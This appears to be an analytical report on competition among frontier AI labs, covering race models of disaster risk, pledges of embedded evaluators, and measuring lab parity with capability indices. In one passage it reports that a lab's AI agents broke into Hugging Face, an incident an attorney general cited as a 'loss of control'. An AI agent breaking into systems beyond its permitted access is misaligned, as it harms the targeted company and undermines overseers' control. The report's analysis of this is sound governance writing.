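A laggard therefore gambles when its technology works well enough to win, when it is likely to lose a lot by waiting, and when a disaster is not too likely. In one of the paper's examples, d is 0.11. If p is 0.14, an attempt would bring the laggard victory only 3% of the time, and it gambles only if L is more than about 0.79, which means it must expect waiting to be nearly as bad as a disaster.

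Now suppose the laggard catches up, so both states are at level 2. Each can deploy a version as capable as the laggard's old one, but in the same example its disaster risk is only 0.01. If both wait until one reaches level 3, each has an even chance of winning and expects to lose e/2. Deploying the weaker version early is better when pe is more than twice its disaster risk. With p at 0.14, that happens once e exceeds about 0.14. Tied states therefore deploy early at far lower enmity than a laggard does, but each attempt is much less risky.

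A narrower gap can therefore raise or lower the total risk. At very low enmity, nobody deploys before level 3, so the gap makes no difference. At moderate enmity, the laggard waits while it is behind but joins in once it catches up, which makes the race more dangerous. At high enmity, a capable laggard deploys its riskiest version while it is behind, and can switch to a safer one if it catches up. A laggard whose technology is too poor to win stays out even at high enmity, and becomes more reckless as its technology improves. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of risk and speed of progress. They also find by calculation that, at high enmity, a tie is safer than a gap in many other cases.

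Catching up has a calming effect only if knowledge makes a given capability safer. This is plausible for a lab that has had more time to study its models. But a lab that catches up by copying a rival's methods or buying more computing power may gain capability without understanding it any better, and then it has no safer version to switch to.

The laggard's gamble also depends on the assumption that a state can win from behind. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues let a laggard's deployment succeed by luck before the leader's does, and they call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial. A trailing lab could win this way if an early release brought in customers who stayed, but not if customers moved to whichever model was best that month.

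Other changes to the model matter less. The main results still hold if there is no perfectly safe third level, if more than two states compete, or if a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it. The last version better fits ordinary accidents at companies.

Safer technology can also bring a cautious laggard back into the race. In a second example in the paper, where e is 0.3, the laggard stays out if deploying its most capable version carries an 18% risk of disaster but deploys if the risk is 16%. Each attempt is safer, but the total risk rises because the less knowledgeable state now makes more attempts. For AI labs, this would mean that a modest improvement in safeguards could lead a trailing lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

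Even if laggards do cut corners, the danger to everyone else depends on what a losing lab can do. In Emery-Xu's model, from *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, a race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety relative to the winner. Fudenberg and Koh take the extreme case in which the loser has no effect. When the leader in their model slows down, the follower keeps racing at full speed but adds no risk until it catches up, because the hazard depends only on the most capable AI model in existence. That assumption is reasonable for dangers that only new capabilities create, but less so for misuse, since a slightly weaker AI model with poor safeguards can be more useful to a criminal than the best one with good safeguards.

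### Leaders and laggards at the same gap

The two views make different predictions about labs separated by the same gap. If closeness matters, a lab should be least cautious when it is level with its best rival, and more cautious the further it leads or trails. If rank matters, a lab two points behind should be less cautious than a lab two points ahead.

In an invented example, two labs normally give outside testers 30 days each, and the gap between them then shrinks to two points on a capability index. Under the first view, both might cut the time to 20 days. Under the second, the leader would still allow 30 days and the runner-up perhaps 15. The average would then be 22.5 days, which would look like evidence for the first view. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when enmity is high, the runner-up's caution should recover as it catches up with the leader, and a lab too far behind to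 win by hurrying has no reason to hurry. The difference in caution between the two labs should therefore be greatest at medium gaps.

A test would need data on how long the same outside tester had with each major model from both labs, and on how the labs ranked on the day each set its schedule. Rankings taken after launch would be misleading because a trailing lab's new model often puts it ahead, so a release it prepared while behind would count as a leader's. Releases for which capability indices disagree about which lab was ahead also can't be used to test the effect of rank.

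Labs also differ in their habits, so it is better to compare how the same lab behaved when it led and when it trailed than to compare it with its rival. The most informative cases would be those where a rival's launch changed the order while a lab was still testing. If the overtaken lab cut its remaining tests short and the new leader kept to its usual schedule for its next model, that would favour the view that falling behind matters more. If both hurried, that would favour the view that being close matters more. The data should also include how long the rival tested its previous model, because a trailing lab that shortens its tests may be copying a hasty leader, as participants in the experiment copied each other, rather than reacting to its own position.

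## The case that competition can reward caution

Labs that copy a hasty rival could also copy a careful one, and Dario Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" rests on that possibility. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that labs would compete on safety. The argument requires only that rival labs care about losing staff, customers or public goodwill to a lab that cares about safety, not that they care about safety themselves.

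### How a safe practice spreads

When a lab adopts a practice that its rivals lack and tells people about it, some of the people it needs choose the lab for that reason. In the November essay, Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. After a few of them tell the companies they turned down about their reason, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Once they adopt it, the first lab no longer stands out and needs another practice to keep its advantage.

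Safety practices can also spread through publication. If a lab publishes a safety technique, rivals can use it without inventing it themselves, so caution takes them fewer resources. Publishing detailed analyses of the risks its models pose also helps the public and governments judge every lab.

Amodei is most confident about the effect on recruits, and says only that there is "sometimes" a similar effect with customers or the media. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, so outsiders can't check the claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, and might copy it, at least until they noticed that it made no difference to hiring.

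Amodei claims only that rivalry brings some rewards for caution, and that these can sometimes outweigh the rewards for haste. He concedes that there is also a commercial race to the bottom. By the end of November he was asking for legislation, which he called the only way to ensure widespread compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What a careful lab could gain

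One possible reward for caution is a trust premium, meaning that customers prefer a lab they trust even when its model is no better. Suppose business customers add the value they place on trust to each model's capability score and buy from the lab with the higher total. Two labs both start at 100. One spends an extra month on outside tests, which lowers its capability score by 1 point because its model is older when it goes on sale, but customers value the assurance at 3 points. The careful lab now leads by 102 to 100, so customers choose it. If its rival had started 10 points ahead, customers would have chosen the rival despite the tests.

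If customers can't see the tests and place no value on them, the careful lab drops to 99 and loses to a rival it had matched. With a 10-point lead, it could have run the same tests and kept its customers. A close race therefore magnifies the effect of caution on sales, whether good or bad. A cautious practice gains sales if customers value it more than what they give up for it, and loses sales otherwise.

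Evidence for a trust premium is thin. Amodei gives no figures, and his company benefits if people believe that safety attracts customers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, who suggested judging AI companies like airlines, by whether they are on time and how long they have gone without a crash. But Reese added that people tolerate serious failures in AI that they would never accept from an airline. As long as they do, caution gives a lab little advantage with customers.

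Possible regulation gives labs another reason to be careful. A lab that already does what a new law requires has less to change when the law takes effect and a better chance of shaping it beforehand. Berkowitz (2026) argued in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. In September 2026, members of Congress were pressing the House Speaker to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. This incentive weakens when regulation looks less likely. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took the White House Accord later that month as a signal that the government would not regulate for now.

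Accidents can also cost a lab far more than the tests that might have prevented them. California sued OpenAI after the lab's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Berkowitz reported that Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because OpenAI had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, by contrast, listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion.

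If an accident would cut the value of a $1 trillion lab by a tenth, tests that make the accident two percentage points less likely are worth $2 billion to the lab's owners. They have to weigh that against the sales the lab would lose during testing. A close rival raises both amounts, because customers can easily switch to it after an accident or when it has a newer model.

### The pledge of embedded evaluators

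If competition rewards caution, close rivals should match a new safety practice within months. Amodei created a test of this on 12 September 2026, when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals to agree. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's and check its training and safety practices as well as its finished models.

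Altman replied two and a half hours later. He called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", according to The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). The agreements took longer. On 16 November, 65 days after the pledge, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of that month, so the prediction held if judged only on timing.

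However, OpenAI's programme was narrower than it had promised. Amodei had proposed ongoing access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Critics told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had far less access than employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He has also written that neither lab is giving evaluators the full access it promised.

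Other companies did not go as far. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" and suggested that labs review one another's models, but he did not explicitly commit his company to embedded evaluators, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay and said the details needed work. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia then signed the White House Accord alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator, who doesn't have to work inside the company. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had already disagreed with calls to slow development, Semafor reported.

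OpenAI had launched its flagship model two days after Anthropic's, so a close rival did match the pledge, while others offered something weaker. But OpenAI replied in two and a half hours, too soon for any recruit to have turned it down over embedded evaluators, so the reply fits Amodei's mechanism badly. Altman may have expected some recruits to do so, but he had other reasons to act. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Altman wrote that the need to slow down had been a main topic at the company for weeks. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In November, OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

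Anthropic's example probably influenced the form of OpenAI's promise, and perhaps its timing, but OpenAI might well have brought in more outside evaluators anyway. A lab copying a rival's practice during a quiet period, after losing recruits or contracts to that rival, would be much better evidence for the race to the top.

### Does a careful leader speed up its rivals?

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to build the most capable models to set an example as the leader, which pushes its rivals to build faster as well as to copy its safety practices. He might accept that trade-off if Anthropic's practices were good enough, but he considers them "woefully inadequate". He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can get others to improve their practices even from second place.

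Amodei accepts that a leading lab accelerates the field, but he argues that a leader also has more influence on other labs' safety practices. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He called its six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz estimates how much a leader accelerates the field or how much it influences other labs' safety practices. A lab that stayed level with its rivals would put less pressure on them to speed up, but on Amodei's reasoning it would also have less influence on their safety practices.

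### Who benefits from caution

Some critics suspect that the leading labs call for caution because it protects their position. Those labs compete with cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months in September. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the requests for a slowdown "very suspicious". Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both also believe the labs' fears are genuine.

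The suspicion is most plausible when a lab asks for rules that would hold back its competitors. In July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese developers rely on both chips and distillation, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Amodei did not, however, support a complete ban on Chinese developers' models.

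The charge that labs seek regulation for their own benefit is less plausible when a lab restricts itself. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their appeals to the government were just a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, though no law required it to, which partly meets his challenge.

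The race-to-the-top argument depends on labs profiting from caution, so their self-interest doesn't refute it. But self-interest can distort which precautions they choose. A large lab might favour expensive tests that newcomers can't afford, even if cheaper tests would catch more of the dangerous behaviour. Von Thun therefore wants public rules, such as the European Union's AI Act, to define what safety requires.

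### Cheap practices and costly ones

If the reward for a practice depends on people noticing it, labs have most reason to copy practices that are visible and easy to adopt. Altman could promise embedded evaluators in a short post, but keeping the promise takes staff time and puts trade secrets at risk. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, describes a more demanding version in which evaluators would have full editorial control and would keep their funding even if their findings embarrassed the lab.

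Slowing down is a harder test of whether competition rewards caution, because it means giving up capability and outsiders can't easily verify it. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned investors before its listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The post also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it postponed. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay became news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution.

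OpenAI did not immediately match the delay. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal, which called for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. Such limits would require OpenAI to give up little until its models came near them. OpenAI could still follow Anthropic's example, since the prediction allows months for it to do so. It has accepted pauses that set it back before, but after its own accidents, not because a rival had slowed down.

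Defenders can reply that even a promise that took little effort to make may become hard to break. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's programme two months later. Evaluators can also publish findings that increase the pressure on a lab. According to NPR, METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed from a report, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

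Even so, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access and resources, or if labs give their findings little weight in decisions. OpenAI will have copied a demanding practice if it gives its assessors wider access after the pilots and changes its plans because of what they find. If it lets the pilots lapse, it will have matched little more than Anthropic's announcement.

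## How to tell when laboratories are near parity

The three views disagree about what a lab does as its nearest rival catches up, so testing them requires measuring the gap between labs. No single benchmark can measure it over several years. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes them, and many older models have no results on the harder one that replaces it.

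Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by linking many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model's score represents its general capability, much as an IQ score does for a person.

### How the index works

Epoch assumes that each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The slope says how sharply results improve as models get better. The expected result of a model on a benchmark is then

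1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% where C equals D. Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 155 should get 73% on it, a model at 165 should get 95%, and one at 175 should get 99%. Ten points of capability are worth 22 percentage points in the middle of the curve and only 4 near the top, which is why an old benchmark says so little about new models.

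Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities (C) and the benchmarks' difficulties (D) together from published results, because neither is known beforehand. Epoch explained when it launched the index that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link the tests they did take.

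The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch, 5 points corresponded at the index's launch to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates. Because of that regularity, a gap in points can be restated in months. Google DeepMind, one of the labs ranked by the index, funded the paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

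### How far the scores can be trusted

A one-point lead in Epoch's table of September 2026 is well within the error. Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the models would have to be about 4.4 points apart for a reader to be fairly sure which was better. The gap needed is probably smaller, because both models took many of the same tests and an odd benchmark would shift both scores.

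Scores also move after publication because Epoch re-estimates the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, and this can change the ranking. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro for first place, 161 to 160. Epoch AI's analysis of leading models through June 2026 put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.77, although neither model had changed.

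Epoch takes some results from the labs, which may report only flattering ones. To reduce this bias, it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. It can do less about labs that train their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

Safeguards can lower a model's score, which is a more awkward problem for the study of caution. Fable 5 refused some requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted the older model's answers, but fell significantly when they counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. A lab that blocks more requests may therefore look further behind than it is, and may seem to catch up if it loosens its safeguards. This could create a correlation between closeness and looser safeguards even if rivalry had no effect on any lab's decisions.

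### Four measures of closeness

The simplest measure is the point difference between the top two labs' best models, but it is hard to interpret because a reader can't tell whether 2 points is a lot.

Dividing the gap between two labs' scores by the rate of progress converts it into time. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In September 2026, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 a score of 165 and GPT-6 Astra 167, so OpenAI led by 2/14 of a year, or about 52 days. The rate must come from the same period as the scores. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so a 2-point gap in the spring of 2024 equaled four months of progress.

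A third measure is the number of days since another lab last held the record. This comes closer to what people mean by a contested lead, but it doesn't account for how close the other labs are. On 1 March 2026, OpenAI had held the record for 80 days, yet Anthropic was 1.2 points, or about a month, behind.

Another method is to count the labs within a chosen distance of the leader, but the count depends heavily on that distance and measures crowding more than closeness. In Epoch's September table, two labs are within 3 points of the top, four within 6 and eight within 8. Six months earlier, three labs were within 3 points, although the top two were slightly further apart than in September.

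A single release can change all four measures. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI led by 4.0 points, or three and a half months. It had held the record for 179 days, and no other lab was within 3 points. The next day, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took a lead of about 20 days.

### Who has led, and for how long

The table groups the record-setting models by lab. The scores up to Fable 5 come from Epoch's September data, and the last two come from its later updates.

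| Lab in the lead | From | Models that set a record (ECI) | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6); GPT-4o, 13 May (128.8) | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (136.6); o1, 17 December (142.7) | 200 |
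| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 (147.1); o3-pro, 10 June (147.5); GPT-5, 7 August (150.0); GPT-5 Pro, 7 October (150.3) | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1); GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February (156.2); GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March (158.6); GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April (161.7) | 180 |
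| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5); Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September (165) | 86 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (167) | – |

Epoch's analysis counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median stay on top of about seven weeks. Only nine of the 17 records set in that period on the September scores passed the lead to another lab, and the rest were labs beating their own records. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* therefore overstated the turnover when it said the lead had "changed hands 17 times". The median stay at the top for a lab was 78 days, or about 11 weeks, over the eight stays that had ended by 9 June. OpenAI led for 80% of the time between the launches of Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5.

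Even nine changes may be too many, because Epoch counts any increase as a new record, however small. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. If a challenger had to win by at least one point, there would be only six changes. Epoch's 17 models also can't exactly match those in the table, because its analysis still named GPT-5.5 Pro as the leader.

GPT-6 Astra made a tenth change in September. Globaia, whose website charts AI progress with Epoch's data, counts 12 changes, with a highest score of 174. Its count must come from a later version of the index. Globaia also lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, so its scores can't be added directly to the table. Mowshowitz reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were level in November.

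### A rule for parity

Based on the table, laboratories could be counted as near parity when the runner-up is within 3 points of the leader. The frontier advances 14 points a year, or about 3 points in the 11 weeks that a lab typically stays on top. A runner-up within that distance could plausibly take the lead with one good release.

The leading labs are considered at parity while the best released models of the top two American labs are within 3 ECI points of each other. This rule excludes open-weight models and ignores interruptions shorter than two weeks, since a lab can hardly rearrange its testing around a change that short.

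Applying the rule to Epoch's scores gives five periods of parity and five in which one lab was clearly ahead. The last two columns show how a stricter or looser threshold would change the result.

| Period | Gap in points | Within 3 | Within 2 | Within 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to 29 February 2024 | 11.5 or more, falling to 5.1 | Apart | Apart | Apart |
| 29 February to 12 September 2024 | 0.3 to 2.3 | Parity | Parity | Parity |
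| 12 September to 22 October 2024 | 6.6, then 3.95 | Apart | Apart | Parity |
| 22 October to 17 December 2024 | 2.4, then 1.5 | Parity | Apart | Parity |
| 17 December 2024 to 24 February 2025 | 7.5, then 6.5 | Apart | Apart | Apart |
| 24 February to 7 August 2025 | 0.6 to 2.4 | Parity | Parity, except 16 April to 5 June | Parity |
| 7 August to 18 November 2025 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Apart | Apart | Parity |
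| 18 November 2025 to 5 March 2026 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Parity | Parity only from 5 February | Parity |
| 5 March to 9 June 2026 | 2.6 to 5.8 | Apart | Apart | Parity, except 23 April to 28 May |
| From 9 June 2026 | 0.8, then about 2 from 3 September | Parity | Parity | Parity |

From the end of February 2024 to the start of September 2026, labs were at parity 66% of the time under this rule. The share is 46% with a threshold of 2 points and 89% with a threshold of 4. The last period is provisional after early September because it depends on the two September scores and the November tie.

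At every threshold, GPT-4's first year and the two months after o1 count as clear leads, and the spring and summer of 2024 count as parity. The result for autumn 2025 is much less certain. GPT-5 led its nearest rival, xAI's Grok 4, by 3.1 points and so missed parity by a tenth of a point, far less than the error in either score. If leads were measured in time instead of points, the weeks from 13 May to 20 June 2024 would no longer count as parity, because 11 weeks of progress at the slower pace of early 2024 amounted to only 1.3 points.

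OpenAI led in all five periods when the labs were not near parity. Anthropic and Google have led only narrowly, except for two days in September 2026 before OpenAI released Astra. The record therefore can't show how either of them behaves with a comfortable lead, and readers could mistake a habit peculiar to OpenAI for an effect of the gap between labs.

### What another choice of model or index would change

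The rule takes each lab's best-scoring model, and since 2025 OpenAI's has usually been a costly "Pro" version that few customers need. Without the Pro versions, OpenAI's lead in spring 2026 drops to between 0.6 and 2.7 points, so the labs are at parity from 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, until June. Fable 5 then leads GPT-5.5 by 3.8 points, which ends parity until 9 July, when GPT-5.6 Sol cuts the gap to 1.4. The two versions of the rule therefore give different results for March to early July 2026, and also for the three weeks before GPT-5.2, when Gemini 3 Pro led the standard GPT-5 by 3.06 points. A finding that depends on releases in either period is weak evidence unless it holds under both versions.

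Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes a rival index, which also put Fable 5 well ahead on its launch day, nearly 5 points above GPT-5.5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 equal at 53, while the ECI put Astra 2 points ahead. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that by mid-November Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60.

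Those points are on a different scale from ECI points. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on the November version, so OpenAI gained 5 points in the 75 days between its two Astra models. At that pace, Fable's 3-point lead equaled about six weeks, still within the 11-week standard for parity. This conversion is rough because it uses only one pair of models. A longer series is hard to build because Artificial Analysis revises its scale. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5.1 at 65, even at a setting below its maximum, and eight days later it scored the same model at 53.

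Arena ratings are based on votes by people who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote each one. A model's rating rises when voters prefer its answer. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its method needs results between 0 and 1. Votes can rank models in a different order from other measures. In Artificial Analysis's vote on 3D scenes, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Fable 5.2 second, the reverse of their places on its main index. National rankings can also vary with the measure. A vendor's blog post, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the claim that American and Chinese models have traded first place several times. On the ECI, no Chinese model has held first place since 2023.

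If Epoch's translation between the two still holds, METR's time horizons should agree with the ECI more often, and a three-point ECI lead would mean that the leader can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as its rival can. But time horizons measure how reliably models finish long tasks, mostly in software, so two labs can be level on them and still differ in other abilities.

### Chinese and open-weight rivals

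Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A rival that far behind is unlikely to overtake a lab that holds a model back for a few weeks. The gap matters more to a lab or government considering a six-month pause.

Some Chinese models have trailed by less than the average. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1 and only 2.95 points below it, when no American rival was within 6 points of o1. If the parity rule included Chinese labs, the only change would be that the five weeks from R1 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would count as parity. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about 5 points or four and a half months behind Fable 5, and slightly above the best Google model in Epoch's September table.

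In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1 appeared, Amodei gave a reason to treat American and Chinese rivals differently. He said one law can cover all American labs, so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. He saw no such mechanism between the United States and China, and feared that if the two were "neck and neck" both would rationally keep pushing ahead. He said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier before R1, and that one Chinese company now could too.

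In the same interview, Amodei described a hypothetical America two years ahead of China that could use six months of its lead to work on safety. He was arguing for export controls on chips, which he thought could widen the gap, but people sometimes take the two years as his estimate of the actual gap. Epoch's average is only seven months, so a country with that lead that used six months for safety would have one month left. On that reasoning, the controls would have to widen the gap considerably to allow the kind of pause he described. In his November essay, Amodei still wanted Washington to maintain them.

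For open-weight models, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The four-month figure agrees with Mozilla's estimate for September, but 8 points is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. A lag counted from release dates can be shorter because the frontier moves in jumps. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points behind the leader when it came out in April 2026, which converts to six and a half months, but a closed model had first passed its score only five months earlier. The true lag may be longer than either method suggests, because Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

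A model's quality may matter more to competition than whether anyone can download it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor to Anthropic, and that he had seen no sign of customers preferring open weights for their own sake. The rule leaves out open-weight models because they are far from the frontier, and it should include them if the gap shrinks to 3 points. For now, open-weight models and closed rivals limit different decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was worth about 1.6 points of progress, which was a small part of its lead over open-weight models but enough to lose a tie with OpenAI.

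Amodei's claim that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart fits Epoch's scores fairly well. The widest gap since February 2024, which o1 opened, was 7.5 points, or a little over six months. Google began to narrow it within five weeks.

### What public scores miss

These are all release dates, but labs have stronger models in-house before the public can test them. OpenAI had finished training Astra some time before Fable 5.1 came out, so Anthropic's two-day lead of 3 points was only over OpenAI's released models. OpenAI's managers knew how good Astra was, so they may not have thought they were behind during those two days.

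Each lab also knows more about its own position than its rivals do. Third-party notes titled *Epoch AI* describe a private version of the ECI that Anthropic runs on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores don't match Epoch's, but they let Anthropic rank an unfinished model against its competitors' released ones. Anthropic also had Artificial Analysis test Fable 5 before launch, so it could expect to take first place on Artificial Analysis's index while other labs could only guess.

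A lab acts on the gap it perceives, which may differ from the gap in today's table. Epoch's history of the record uses current estimates for old models. A manager deciding on a schedule in June 2026 might have seen Anthropic one point ahead on one day and a fraction behind on another. A study of such a decision should use the scores available at the time, together with whatever the lab's staff said about their rivals. Launch announcements at least show which rivals a lab is watching. OpenAI, for example, promoted GPT-6.2 Astra by citing its win over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But Fable's result covered 113 tasks and Astra's covered 122, as IBTimes UK noted, and a company selling a model has no reason to emphasize the tests it lost.

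Labs that are level overall can still be far apart in one field. Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In November, Anthropic's own results showed Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, 53.9% to 51.4%, though Fable 5.2 scored higher on most other tests.

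The nearest competitor also depends on what customers are buying. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the same price for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). Gemini 4 Carbon was due to cost half as much from December, after an introductory discount, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 and $4.50. A company with simple tasks and a tight budget might choose between Gemini and Qwen without considering the pair at the top of the index. A security firm that needs a model with fewer blocks on cyber work, such as Mythos 5.2, has a different set of options.

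Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which help when the gap between labs differs by field. For judging whether a lab cut its cyber tests because a rival was close, the Cyber ECI is a better guide than the general index. It includes cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and it can rank specialised models that have too few other results for a general score.

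## Testing time and outside testers' access before release

The best-known claim that a lab cut its tests because rivals were close comes from the *Financial Times*. In April 2025 it reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that testers now got only days with a new model, sometimes less than a week. GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. OpenAI was about to release o3, a reasoning model, and the sources said it wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites one current tester who called the haste "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

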